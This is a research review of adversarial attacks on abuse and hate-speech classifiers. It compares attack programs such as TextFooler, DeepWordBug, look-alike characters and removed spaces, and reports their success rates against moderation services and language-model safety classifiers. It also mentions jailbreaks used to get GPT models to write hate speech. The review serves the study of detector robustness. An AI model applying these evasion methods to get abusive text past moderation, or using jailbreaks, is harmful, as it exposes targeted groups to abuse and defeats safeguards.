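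*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) replaces words with ones that BERT predicts for the same position, or inserts predicted words. The results tend to read more naturally, but a word that fits the context may mean the opposite, like "satisfied" in the review above. The sentence encoder let that change through, presumably because the two versions share almost all their words. In other reviews, BAE replaced "rotten" with "fresh" and "never manages" with "still manages". These changes reverse the meaning, so the classifier's new label is correct, as it was when "amateurish" became "enthusiastic".

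An abusive text can also remain abusive after substitution. In the Wikipedia comment, TextFooler and Genetic both replaced the insult with another of similar meaning, and the classifier let the comment through.

#### Population search

Genetic and PSO (particle swarm optimisation) work on many altered versions of a text at once. Genetic keeps the versions with the lowest scores, combines pairs of them and makes further random changes. PSO moves each version towards the best ones found so far. Because both methods change several words before testing the result, they can find combinations of changes that greedy search misses, such as changes to two words that duplicate each other.

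They are slow, however. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, Genetic took 54 seconds per text and PSO took 102, compared with 6 for TextFooler. They can also run out of queries before they finish, especially under a cap like the 500 that Asthana and colleagues set. They may also change more of the text than they need to. Genetic's version of the film review has eight new words and reads badly, though it still sounds dissatisfied.

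#### Gradients

HotFlip uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of every possible swap without trying each one. In the toy scorer, where s is the current score, the estimate for replacing a word with weight w_old by one with weight w_new is

change in score ≈ s(1 − s)(w_new − w_old)

For "rubbish" and "nonsense", that is 0.89 × 0.11 × (0.4 − 2.0), or about −0.16. The score actually falls by 0.27. The estimate has the right sign but is too small because it is a straight-line approximation, and replacing a word is a large step. HotFlip partly compensates with beam search, which keeps several promising versions of the text at each stage. According to Alsmadi and colleagues, HotFlip's developers argue that this works better than greedy search.

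Full access to a model doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. On Zeng's film reviews, HotFlip succeeded about half as often as TextFooler, which used only the model's scores. Gao and colleagues found that choosing words by the size of their gradient did much less damage than DeepWordBug's own rankings. This is weaker evidence against HotFlip, because HotFlip estimates the effect of particular swaps instead of ranking words by gradient size. An outsider could run HotFlip only on a substitute for a platform's model.

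#### Visual similarity

VIPER chooses its look-alike letters without any information about the victim classifier. It therefore can't target the words that affect the classification, and it changes far more characters than necessary. Zeng and colleagues measured 24 character edits per review for VIPER, compared with 8 for DeepWordBug.

They also measured how similar the altered texts were to the originals, and VIPER's scored only 0.22 against 0.87 for TextFooler's. A reader would probably rank them differently. The scores come from a sentence encoder, which handles unfamiliar characters as poorly as the classifier under attack does. An automatic similarity score can therefore be too low for a disguised text and too high for one that means the opposite of the original.

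### Why a misspelling confuses a model and not a reader

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, units that the model represents with learned numbers. The splitting method determines how a misspelling changes the model's input.

A word-level model reads every word outside its dictionary as the same "unknown" token, so it can't use what it learned about the original word. An attacker can therefore misspell a word instead of having to find a synonym with a low weight. If the toy scorer gives unknown words a weight of 0, writing "rubbsih" for "rubbish" lowers the score to 0.52, and also writing "uselses" for "useless" lowers it to 0.18.

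A random edit is more likely to produce another dictionary word than Gao and colleagues suggest. They argue that this will rarely happen, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a typical dictionary has no more than 50,000 words. But an edited word is much closer to real words than a random string is, as "moon" shows, and short words have many real words close to them.

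BERT splits words into pieces, so "rubbsih" might become "rub", "bs" and "ih", and the model has probably seen too few such sequences in training to connect them with "rubbish". A character-level model takes in individual letters, most of which are still in the right place.

In tests on film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues found that these two kinds of model were more vulnerable to misspellings than word-level models. Suppose an attacker has 100 different misspellings of "rubbish". A word-level model turns all of them into the same unknown token, so if one doesn't work, none will. A character-level model gets 100 different inputs, and the attacker needs only one that works. Pruthi and colleagues could reduce the accuracy of each kind of model to the level of guessing by changing two letters per sentence.

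In Gao's experiments, however, the character-level network lost less accuracy than the word-level one. This could be because DeepWordBug makes a random edit without testing alternatives, so it doesn't benefit from the larger choice of edits, whereas the Pruthi attack tests every edit. Character-level models may well handle accidental typos better but do worse against an attacker who can send many queries.

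Readers don't have this problem because they don't look words up letter by letter. Pruthi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people understood words with jumbled inner letters when the first and last letters stayed in place, so their attack changes only inner letters and leaves words of fewer than four letters alone. Readers also use the rest of the sentence. After "your report is useless", there are few words that "rubbsih" could plausibly be.

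An attack can also replace letters with look-alike characters. Computers store each letter as a number, and the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers even where they look identical on the screen. Swapping one for the other changes the word the software receives without changing what a reader sees.

### When does an attack transfer to another model?

An attacker who can't see a platform's scores can run one of these programs on a substitute model, but this only helps if the altered text also gets past the platform's model.

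In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested whether texts that fool one model also fool others, using 63 models trained on news stories and film reviews. They attacked each model by replacing words with dictionary synonyms, then submitted 500 of the texts that fooled it to the other models. The table gives the average share of these texts that a second model also misclassified, for a greedy attack on news stories. LSTMs process a text word by word, CNNs scan short runs of words, and the BERT family includes RoBERTa and a smaller relative, ALBERT.

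| Model the texts were made for | LSTM misclassified | CNN misclassified | BERT family misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Even between models of the same kind, fewer than half of the texts that fooled one model also fooled another. Texts made for BERT-type models fooled LSTMs nearly twice as often as texts made for LSTMs fooled BERT-type models. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, while other models often focus on a few keywords, so changing a handful of words affects BERT-type models less.

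Some models are easier to fool than others whatever the source of the text, so the team first needed a baseline. They trained each design twice from different random starting points and measured transfer between the two copies. To find out what drives transfer, they then varied one feature at a time and recorded how far transfer fell below this baseline. Under the greedy attack, transfer fell by about 29 percentage points with a different way of splitting text into tokens, 15 to 20 with a different network design, 9 to 11 with different word vectors and 5 to 7 with a different depth. Under a genetic attack the order was the same, but no feature changed transfer by more than 5 points.

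Character-level models were harder to fool with transferred texts than word-level models. This is compatible with Pruthi and colleagues' findings, because Yuan's attacks replaced whole words and the attacker couldn't test variants on the target.

Other studies report anything from almost no transfer to a great deal. Jin and colleagues altered film reviews so that they fooled a CNN, then gave them to BERT. It classified 90.2% of them correctly, only slightly below its 90.9% accuracy on ordinary reviews. *Adversary for Social Good* (2023), which alters texts to hide the writer's age or gender, reports transfer rates of 31% to 77% between different networks.

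Gao and colleagues found that texts altered to fool one model also cut the accuracy of other LSTMs from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. But they allowed 30 edits per text, and the news stories in their datasets average about 41 words, so the program could alter nearly three quarters of the words in a typical story. A text changed that much should fool most word-level models, whichever one it was made for.

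The type of task doesn't explain the variation either. Jin and colleagues found more transfer when models judged whether one sentence follows from another than when they classified reviews. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports more transfer for reviews, although it describes its result as consistent with that of Jin and colleagues.

It also isn't clear which substitute an attacker should choose. Jin and colleagues conclude that texts made for BERT transfer best, and Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reports the same for transformers in general. But in three of the four cases where Jin's figures compare BERT with another model on the same target, the other model's texts did at least as well. Yuan and colleagues found that texts made for BERT transferred slightly worse than others. The more consistent finding is that BERT is hard to fool with texts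 made for older networks.

Conditions are worse for an attack on a platform than in most of these tests. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, distinguishes transfer to the same design trained on different data, to a different design for the same task, and to a model that differs in both. It adds that attacks become much weaker whenever they move to a new model. Yuan and colleagues trained all their models for each task on the same data, an advantage that an outsider attacking a platform doesn't have. The attacker may still be able to match the tokenisation, because public pretrained models come with their own tokeniser and the platform may have built its classifier on one of them. None of these transfer experiments used abuse classifiers.

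Attackers can improve their chances by attacking several substitute models together. Yuan and colleagues averaged the outputs of a small group of models and searched for texts that fooled the average. They chose the group with a genetic algorithm that favoured sets where, for every target model, texts made against at least one member transferred well to that target. The texts that fooled the average transferred clearly better than those made for a single model. *TF-Attack* (2024) reported that in-depth research on how to improve the transfer of text attacks was still lacking.

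Yuan and colleagues also used the successful texts to derive word replacement rules that need no queries. Some of the news stories altered by these rules fooled all 63 models, including one in which "Chairman Bush" replaced "President Bush". All the models were trained on the same news stories, so they had probably learned the same associations between words and topics. Classifiers trained on the Davidson tweets could similarly share weaknesses. A platform's model would share them only if its training data had similar patterns.

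## How often do the attacks succeed, and is the altered text still abusive?

Twelve attack programs had success rates ranging from 13% to 83% against classifiers trained on the Davidson dataset. People who read samples of the altered tweets still rated about four in five toxic, so the best program got a still-toxic tweet past the classifier in roughly two out of three attempts. Some older and much simpler attacks were even more effective, but only against models that treat every misspelling as an unknown word.

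### Simple edits against the classifiers of 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues tested six simple edits on the hateful test texts of seven classifiers, all with pre-BERT designs. Their program made each edit by rule, without querying the classifier, so each text got only one try. They measured the drop in F1 for the hateful class.

F1 isn't an attack success rate, but the edits left the harmless texts alone, which makes it possible to convert one into the other. With P hateful texts in the test set, F1 equals 2TP / (TP + FP + P), and the attack changes only TP. If F1 falls from F to F′, the classifier has lost this share of the hateful texts it used to catch:

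(1 − F′/F) / (1 − F′/2)

A fall from 0.50 to 0.30, for example, means a loss of 0.40 / 0.85, or 47%. The table applies the formula to two logistic regressions, one using words and trained on the Davidson tweets with their three labels, and the other using short character sequences and trained on Wikipedia comments. The "retrained" columns give F1 under the same attack after adversarial training, for which the team added edited copies of the training texts with their correct labels.

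| Edit | Words, Davidson: F1 | Caught texts lost | F1, retrained | Characters, Wikipedia: F1 | Caught texts lost | F1, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | – | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Two inner letters swapped | 0.30 | 47% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 29% | 0.71 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.04 | 94% | 0.48 | 0.61 | 27% | 0.74 |
| Spaces inserted into words | 0.18 | 70% | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0% | 0.71 |
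| All spaces removed | 0.01 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.54 | 38% | 0.75 |
| Common English words added | 0.48 | 5% | 0.44 | 0.48 | 47% | 0.68 |
| Words from harmless training texts added | 0.45 | 13% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 49% | 0.67 |

Removing the spaces cut all five word-based classifiers to an F1 of 0.01 or less. Both character models stayed at 0.47 or above under all six edits. The team's strongest attack removed the spaces and added the word "love". It left the word-based classifiers at 0.01 or less and the character models at 0.52 and 0.55.

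A word-based model treats a misspelling such as "rubbsih" as an unknown word, but a character model splits it into overlapping sequences of one to five characters. All seven single letters and the sequences "rub" and "ubb" also occur in "rubbish", so the character model still has some of the evidence it would get from the correct spelling. The difference between the models is even bigger when spaces are removed. A word-based model then reads the whole text as one unknown word and classifies it by whatever label it associates with unknown words, while a character model loses only the sequences that mark where words begin and end. Adding words works on both kinds of model because it leaves the abusive words intact.

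Part of the difference between the character and word-based models could come from the data, since both character models were trained on Wikipedia comments and all five word-based models on tweets. The results for spaces, though, follow from how the models process text and would probably hold on any dataset. These results cover only edits that nobody has tested on the model first. An attacker who can try many misspellings may find a character model easier to attack, as Pruthi's experiments on film reviews suggested.

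Retraining helped most against predictable edits. The program always replaced a given letter with the same digit, so retraining covered many of the new spellings, and the Davidson classifier's F1 returned to 0.48. Swaps and extra spaces are harder to cover because they vary from text to text. A word of n letters can be split in n − 1 places. Removing all the spaces turns each training text into one long word that will hardly ever occur again, so retraining a word-based model did not help. Retraining against added words made the three-label Davidson classifier worse, which Gröndahl and colleagues attribute to its imbalanced labels. They retrained each model for one attack and tested it on that same attack, so the recoveries are close to a best case.

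A spelling checker raised the Davidson classifier's F1 on tweets with swapped letters from 0.30 to only 0.37. For two networks trained on the racist and sexist tweets, it raised F1 from 0.27 and 0.40 to almost 0.70. Perhaps the Davidson tweets contain more slang that a spelling checker doesn't recognize.

### Twelve attack programs against three transformers

Asthana and colleagues tested stronger attackers on stronger models. They attacked fine-tuned versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Their twelve attack programs search for a version of the text that the classifier mislabels, with at most 500 queries each. The table gives success rates over all three models for the three abuse datasets. FasterGenetic and IGA are variants of Genetic.

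| Attack | Davidson tweets | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments (news sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83% | 82% | 98% |
| DeepWordBug | 76% | 79% | 99% |
| VIPER | 67% | 66% | 75% |
| BAE | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| TextBugger (letters) | 56% | 65% | 95% |
| TextBugger (letters and words) | 54% | 74% | 97% |
| IGA | 54% | 0% | 64% |
| Pruthi | 40% | 35% | 67% |
| HotFlip | 35% | 37% | 75% |
| PSO | 35% | 31% | 62% |
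| FasterGenetic | 33% | 32% | 66% |
| Genetic | 13% | 45% | 80% |

The number of successes implies about 6,000 attempts per program on the Davidson tweets, or about 2,000 per model, so chance explains little of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. It also implies that the classifiers caught about 97% of the toxic test tweets before the attack. They would catch about 17% if every writer used TextFooler. An attacker who ran all twelve programs would get at least 83% of the tweets through, and more if another program succeeded where TextFooler failed.

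Changing more of the text did not make attacks much more successful. Across the six datasets in *TCAB*, three of which are sentiment datasets, DeepWordBug produced more successful attacks than any other program while changing 20% of the words on average, or about three words in a typical 14-word Davidson tweet. The choice of model mattered less than the choice of attack. Across all six datasets, attacks succeeded in 61% of attempts against XLNet, 63% against BERT and 66% against RoBERTa.

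### Why were the tweets harder to flip than news comments?

The twelve success rates average 79% for Civil Comments but only 51% for the Davidson tweets. Asthana and colleagues don't test why, so any explanation here would be conjecture.

The balance of labels may partly explain this. When no word in a text points either way, a well-calibrated classifier should give a score close to the share of toxic texts in its training data, which would be about 0.83 for the Davidson tweets and about 0.08 for Civil Comments. An attacker can therefore get a news comment past the classifier by disguising every abusive word, but may also have to make a tweet look positively harmless.

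But the Wikipedia comments don't fit this explanation. Fewer than 10% of them are toxic, and the average success rate on them is also 51%. Their length, 68 words on average, may have made them harder to attack, because a program that uses many of its queries to rank the words has fewer left to try substitutes. IGA, which failed completely on the Wikipedia comments, had particular trouble with very long texts.

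Short texts can also be hard to attack because Genetic can change only a limited share of the words and must replace them with close synonyms. In a 14-word tweet full of slang, these limits could leave it with hardly any options. That would explain why its success rate was 13% on the tweets and 80% on the news comments. The query limit can't explain the gap, since the comments are more than three times as long.

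Civil Comments may also contain many borderline cases. If a comment scores just above the threshold, almost any edit can push it below. All twelve programs fooled the classifier on the same comment fairly often, as we would expect if many comments were borderline. Comparing the original scores of toxic texts in the three datasets would test this. To test the effect of label balance, researchers could remove most of the toxic tweets from the Davidson training data, retrain the classifiers and attack the same test tweets again.

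### Classifiers trained on other tweets

Comparable success rates for text classifiers trained on the Founta dataset are hard to find. *HateVersarial* (Grolman, Binyamini and colleagues, 2022) tests an attack on Twitter hate-speech detectors, but these detectors classify users and the dataset is a different one, "Hateful Users on Twitter". The attack alters entries in a table of features instead of rewording tweets, and tries to change as few features as possible. It can make a hateful user look normal or a normal user look hateful. It succeeded in 75% of cases without knowledge of the model and in 88% with full knowledge, but these rates don't show how easily a reworded tweet would get past a Founta-trained classifier.

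The HateCheck results for a Founta-trained BERT model don't show how often attacks would succeed, because the test uses a fixed set of disguised sentences and nobody searched for edits that would fool this particular model. If label balance matters as much as conjectured above, Founta-trained classifiers should be easier to fool than the Davidson-trained ones in *TCAB*, because well under half of the Founta training tweets are abusive or hateful.

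In *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection* (2025), Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested two attacks on many more kinds of classifier, trained on 19,994 tweets, 19% of them bullying. One attack follows TextFooler and replaces influential words with synonyms. The other replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Both use the classifier's scores.

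The table shows five of the classifiers. A GRU is a network similar to an LSTM, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. KNN gives a tweet the most common label among the seven most similar training tweets. CyberBERT is a BERT model fine-tuned to detect bullying. The last column is the original recall multiplied by the share of synonym attacks that failed.

| Classifier | Recall before attack | Success, synonyms | Success, look-alike letters | Estimated recall after synonym attack |
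|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 49% | 87% | 42% | 6% |
| LSTM | 50% | 59% | not given | 21% |
| XGBoost | 74% | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| CyberBERT | 79% | 15% | 10% | 67% |
| KNN | 14% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

The estimates are rough because the attackers could also aim to get harmless tweets flagged, and the success rates may include those attempts. Juarez and colleagues count KNN among the more resistant models, but this version caught only 14% of the bullying tweets before any attack.

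CyberBERT did much better, with high recall and an attack success rate of only 15%. TextFooler reached 83% on the Davidson tweets against BERT and two similar models, and the difference may be partly due to the attack itself. Juarez and colleagues set a minimum of 0.1 for accepting a substitution that doesn't flip the label at once. If that means the score has to fall by at least 0.1, their program can't lower a confident model's score in smaller steps, as TextFooler can. CyberBERT was also trained on different tweets, with a different balance of labels. The result is much stronger evidence that CyberBERT withstood this attack than that it would withstand others.

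The missing figure for LSTM needs care too. Every look-alike letter turned a word into one that the model didn't know, so Juarez and colleagues considered the attack inapplicable and left the cell blank. But an attacker would be quite happy to turn an insult into an unknown word. The blank doesn't mean that the model resisted. (Their summary also gives 44% as the highest success rate for look-alike letters, while the detailed results include 49% for another version of KNN.)

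*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists other recent results. In a 2024 experiment, look-alike and invisible characters cut the accuracy of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on hate speech from 91.8% to 13.1%. If the attacker altered every text that the model had classified correctly, the success rate is 1 − 13.1/91.8, or 86%. In a 2025 experiment, an LSTM kept 70% of its original accuracy, so the same calculation gives a success rate of 30%. The experiments used different data, models and attacks, so these rates don't show that one kind of model is safer.

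All these programs use the classifier's scores, which ordinary users rarely see. Aggarwal and Zesch asked people to choose which words of a post they would obscure, then applied twelve ways of obscuring them to posts from four datasets. This harmed classification almost as much as when a program with full access to the model chose the words, and much more than when the words came from a general dictionary. People evidently guess quite well which words a classifier relies on, so the high success rates are more relevant to ordinary users than the programs' need for scores would suggest.

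### Does a flipped label mean a real evasion?

A label can also flip because the text is no longer abusive. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program turned an insult into "capable geeks".

In the crowdworkers' ratings for *TCAB*, 80.7% of the altered Davidson tweets kept their original label. Multiplying this by TextFooler's success rate gives a rough correction:

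0.83 × 0.807 = 0.67

About 67% of the attacked tweets would then be unflagged and still toxic to readers. The same calculation with each program's own ratings gives the following figures.

| Attack | Success on Davidson tweets | Label preserved | Success with label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 83% | 82% | 68% |
| DeepWordBug | 76% | 87% | 66% |
| VIPER | 67% | 82% | 55% |
| BAE | 61% | 78% | 48% |
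| Genetic | 13% | 84% | 11% |

The correction lowers the success rate much more for film reviews. On a set of short reviews, TextFooler flipped 94% of the labels, but people agreed with the original label for only 43% of its altered texts. Counting only those texts as successes lowers the rate to about 40%. The review classifiers therefore look more vulnerable than the Davidson-trained ones by raw success rate, but less vulnerable after the correction.

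The corrected numbers are all rough estimates, because the workers rated only about 30 altered tweets for each combination of program and model, or about 90 per program. Each preservation rate is therefore uncertain by about eight percentage points either way, and TextFooler's lead over DeepWordBug in the last column could easily be due to chance.

The workers also rated only altered tweets. Some unaltered tweets from the toxic class would probably have failed the check too, given how often people disagreed about the Davidson labels. If the workers would have called 90% of the originals toxic, about half of the tweets that failed would have done so without any attack, and the 80.7% figure would understate how often the programs preserved the meaning.

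The figure may be too high for hate speech. The workers rated only toxicity, so if a program replaced a slur with a general insult, the tweet could go from hateful to merely offensive and still pass. Few of the toxic Davidson tweets were hateful before the attacks, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether hate survives an attack. *HateBench* (2025) applied a stricter test to hate speech written by language models, requiring the altered text to remain hateful towards the same group. Between 71% and 100% of the altered texts passed, depending on the attack and excluding one that paraphrased whole texts.

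Preserving a text's label is also easier than preserving its meaning. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, conclude that up to 70% of the texts that attack programs generate should be discarded because their meaning has changed. This doesn't contradict the 80.7%, because the 70% is an upper limit and an insult can change its meaning and remain an insult. A writer who just wants to hurt someone may not mind the change, but one who wants to spread a particular claim would.

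A person using an attack program can read its output, reject a result such as "capable geeks", and try again, perhaps with another program. The correction applies to a fully automatic attack, so a patient human attacker should do better.

Gröndahl's team did not have people rate the altered texts. For swapped letters and digits, they relied on psychological research on reading. They concede that text without spaces is noticeably harder to read, but argue that readers can recover the words and that an abuser will accept the added difficulty. That seems plausible for a short tweet, but the team did not test it, even though removing spaces was the most effective attack.

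### Filtering out the failures

Zhu and colleagues tried to remove invalid texts automatically. They ran 25 versions of known attacks on toxic Wikipedia comments and Davidson tweets, and passed the results through a series of filters. At each stage, people judged a random sample of 200 texts.

| Stage | Texts left | Judged toxic | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
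| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural text removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic text removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

*TaeBench* kept only 28% of its raw texts, partly because almost half were duplicates, so the other 72% were not all failed attacks. People judged nearly nine in ten of the raw texts toxic. This is somewhat higher than the 80.7% in *TCAB*, but the two teams used different attacks, instructions and raters, and *TaeBench* includes Wikipedia comments.

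The last filter also removed a lot of valid text, since most of what it discarded was probably still toxic. It kept a text only if two models both classed it as toxic, and one of them, a small language model, was right just 76% of the time even in its better version. Based on the human ratings, about 48,000 of the 401,782 texts at that stage were non-toxic, and about 15,000 of these passed the filter. So roughly 33,000 of the 137,000 texts it removed were non-toxic, and the other three quarters were toxic. These are rough estimates because they are based on samples of 200.

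The filter keeps only altered texts that two automatic models still classify as toxic, so it may have removed some of the texts that best evade detection. The filtered collection could therefore understate how well altered texts get past other classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues then submitted 15,989 filtered texts made from Davidson tweets to four moderation tools. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit run with the language model GPT-3.5, missed 7% of them. The open-source classifier Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service each missed about 36%, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier built on a language model, missed 67%. The attack programs had never queried these tools, so some of the altered tweets also evade classifiers they were not designed to fool.

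But the percentages include tweets that a tool would have passed before any change, so they aren't attack success rates in the usual sense. Many Davidson tweets are offensive without being hateful, and a tool with a narrower definition of harm would pass a lot of them. For the Wikipedia comments, the team did compare the originals with the altered texts, and the tools missed more of the altered ones.

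### Does it matter if the text looks altered?

A reader may understand an altered text and still notice something odd about it. For *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras showed crowdworkers film reviews, some original and some altered by one of four attack programs. The workers rated each review from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

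The workers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals. The share was highest for reviews altered by BAE (35%), followed by the Pruthi attack, which misspells words (30%). TextFooler and Genetic were both at 21%, only slightly above the originals. The workers rarely agreed with each other, giving the same rating to only 43 of the 315 reviews that had three ratings each.

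How often people suspect that a text was altered depends a good deal on the question they are asked. Tonni and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which people had to choose between "human-written" and "computer-altered", and suspected 60% of altered texts and 21% of originals. In Tonni and colleagues' own study, the figures are 71% and 61% if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion. Expectations also matter, since suspicion rose for both original and altered reviews in a smaller round where they told workers that most of the reviews were altered.

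A reader who thinks a program wrote a fake review will ignore it, but the target of an insult can see that somebody disguised a word and still be hurt by it. Tonni and colleagues mention an argument from earlier work that an attacker who wants to get offensive content past a filter doesn't need to hide the changes from readers. Odd-looking text does carry some risk for the attacker even after it gets past the filter, since readers may report it and developers can train software to recognise it.

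Naturalness is therefore a questionable requirement for altered abuse. *TaeBench* suggested that raters ask whether the writer seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to disguise the meaning, and a text that looks like this could count as unnatural. But people do this in real posts, as the tweets with Cyrillic letters show. A filter trained on such ratings may discard realistic evasions along with clumsy ones.

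## Do the findings hold for today's moderation systems and for hate written by language models?

Recent moderation services depend heavily on particular words, which is also the main weakness of the classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta tweets. The published attack programs still work against these services. But success rates from one system don't apply to another, because they depend on the texts, the threshold and the definition of hate.

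### Hate written by language models

*HateBench* tests detectors on texts written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four smaller language models that anyone can download. The research team asked each model for positive, neutral and negative remarks about 34 groups, such as Muslims, women and migrant workers. They asked both directly and with two jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

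The researchers labelled the 11,016 answers themselves, using the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people for who they are. They set aside 3,178 refusals and found that 3,641 of the remaining 7,838 texts were hateful. Only 340 of the hateful texts came from direct requests, and the rest came from jailbreaks.

The team ran eight detectors on these texts and got macro F1 scores from 0.73 to 0.86. The table shows four of the detectors. Text-Moderation is OpenAI's older moderation model. TweetHate is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets, so it is the most similar to the victim classifiers in earlier sections. LFTW is a RoBERTa model trained on texts that people wrote to fool a classifier. The human-written comments come from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

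| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| text-Moderation | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LFTW | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| TweetHate | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The detectors generally did better on machine-written text than on comments by people, so machine authorship alone doesn't make hate harder to detect. But they did worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, and *HateBench* suggests that detectors can't identify hate written by more capable models.

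The paper's figures suggest that Perspective's score fell on GPT-4's texts because it flagged so many harmless ones, not because it missed more hate. It classified only 46.3% of the 726 non-hateful texts correctly, so it wrongly flagged about 390. With that many false alarms, its macro F1 could not have exceeded 0.63 even if it had caught all 321 hateful texts. The reported 0.62 implies that it caught about 98% of them, compared with about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts by the same calculation.

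The reason is probably profanity, which appeared in about 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Much of it may come from the jailbreaks, which can make a model swear even when it says something kind. The paper doesn't give the figures needed to repeat the calculation for the other detectors. Because one model swears more than the other, comparing the two is weak evidence that detection gets worse as language models improve.

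### What the attacks cost and achieve

The team then ran attack programs on 120 hateful texts that Perspective, text-Moderation and TweetHate had all flagged. They call the threat a "hate campaign", in which someone generates hateful posts by machine and alters each one until it evades detection.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attacks on the same texts, with OpenAI's newer omni-Moderation in place of text-Moderation. In the table of attack success rates, the omni-Moderation column comes from this paper and the other three from *HateBench*. PWWS replaces words with dictionary synonyms, and Paraphrase has a language model reword the whole text. The restricted version of TextFooler leaves the names of groups unchanged.

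| Attack | Perspective | text-Moderation (older) | omni-Moderation (newer) | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 75.8% |
| TextBugger | 84.9% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| PWWS | 93.3% | 90.3% | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| TextFooler | 96.6% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| TextFooler, restricted | 85.2% | 95.5% | 82.5% | 95.2% |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% | 93.9% | 92.0% | 83.3% |

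*HateBench* gives a success rate of 0.966 for its strongest attack, TextFooler. That figure is for Perspective, and the rates for the other two detectors were slightly higher.

The main burden of an attack is the number of queries it needs. In *HateBench*, attacks averaged from 11 queries per text for Paraphrase to 504 for PWWS. TextFooler took 38 seconds per text against Perspective there, apparently with a generous quota. Becker and colleagues worked under the limits for free accounts and needed more than five minutes per text against either Perspective or omni-Moderation. At that speed, a thousand texts would take about four days.

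An attacker can reduce the number of queries to the real service to one per text by preparing the texts on a stand-in model. In *HateBench*, between 21% and 50% of these texts went undetected. This success rate is much lower than for direct attacks, but still useful to someone who can produce as many texts as they like.

### How much of it was still hateful?

The *HateBench* team checked about 30 altered texts for each attack and detector. A text passed if it was still hateful and still targeted the same group. Multiplying the pass rate by the attack success rate, as for the Davidson tweets, gives a rough rate of real evasions:

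| Attack | Detector | Success | Still equally hateful | Real evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Perspective | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| TextFooler, restricted | Perspective | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| TextFooler | text-Moderation | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| TextFooler, restricted | text-Moderation | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Paraphrase | Perspective | 82% | 35% | 29% |
| Paraphrase | text-Moderation | 94% | 44% | 42% |

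The restricted TextFooler had a lower success rate than the ordinary version but produced more real evasions. The ordinary version often changed the name of the group, so the text no longer attacked the same people. Paraphrasing was less effective than it appeared, because the paraphrasing model often dropped the hate or the target. Becker and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training was responsible.

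Becker and colleagues made the same check on only ten texts per attack and detector. For every attack except Paraphrase, between 70% and 100% of the texts were still as hateful as the originals. For omni-Moderation, the figures were 80% for DeepWordBug, 70% for TextFooler and 100% for the restricted version. Nearly all the texts that failed the check were still hateful but no longer aimed at the original target.

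If 80% of DeepWordBug's successes left the text equally hateful, then about 57% of its attempts got such text past omni-Moderation. But the 80% is based on eight out of ten samples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The larger *HateBench* samples are better evidence that most successful attacks on these services preserve the hate.

### Is OpenAI's newer model harder to fool?

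Becker and colleagues conclude that omni-Moderation is slightly more robust than text-Moderation, by about 5 percentage points. That figure averages the differences in attack success without regard to their direction. TextFooler succeeded more often against omni-Moderation, and with that increase offset against the decreases, attack success fell by about 4 points on average.

Most of the differences are too small to support conclusions. The published rates are consistent with a total of 114 texts, so TextBugger's drop from 83.3% to 77.2% is a difference of seven texts. Only the restricted TextFooler's 13-point drop is clearly larger than chance would explain. This result is also the most relevant, because that attack nearly always keeps the text hateful. TextFooler's 99.1% overstates the problem, because omni-Moderation was probably right to pass some texts that no longer attacked a protected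 group.

The repeated attacks on Perspective had success rates within 2.5 percentage points of those in *HateBench*. The *HateBench* team had sent their results to OpenAI and Jigsaw, which acknowledged them. The similar rates suggest that Jigsaw did not make Perspective noticeably harder to attack afterwards.

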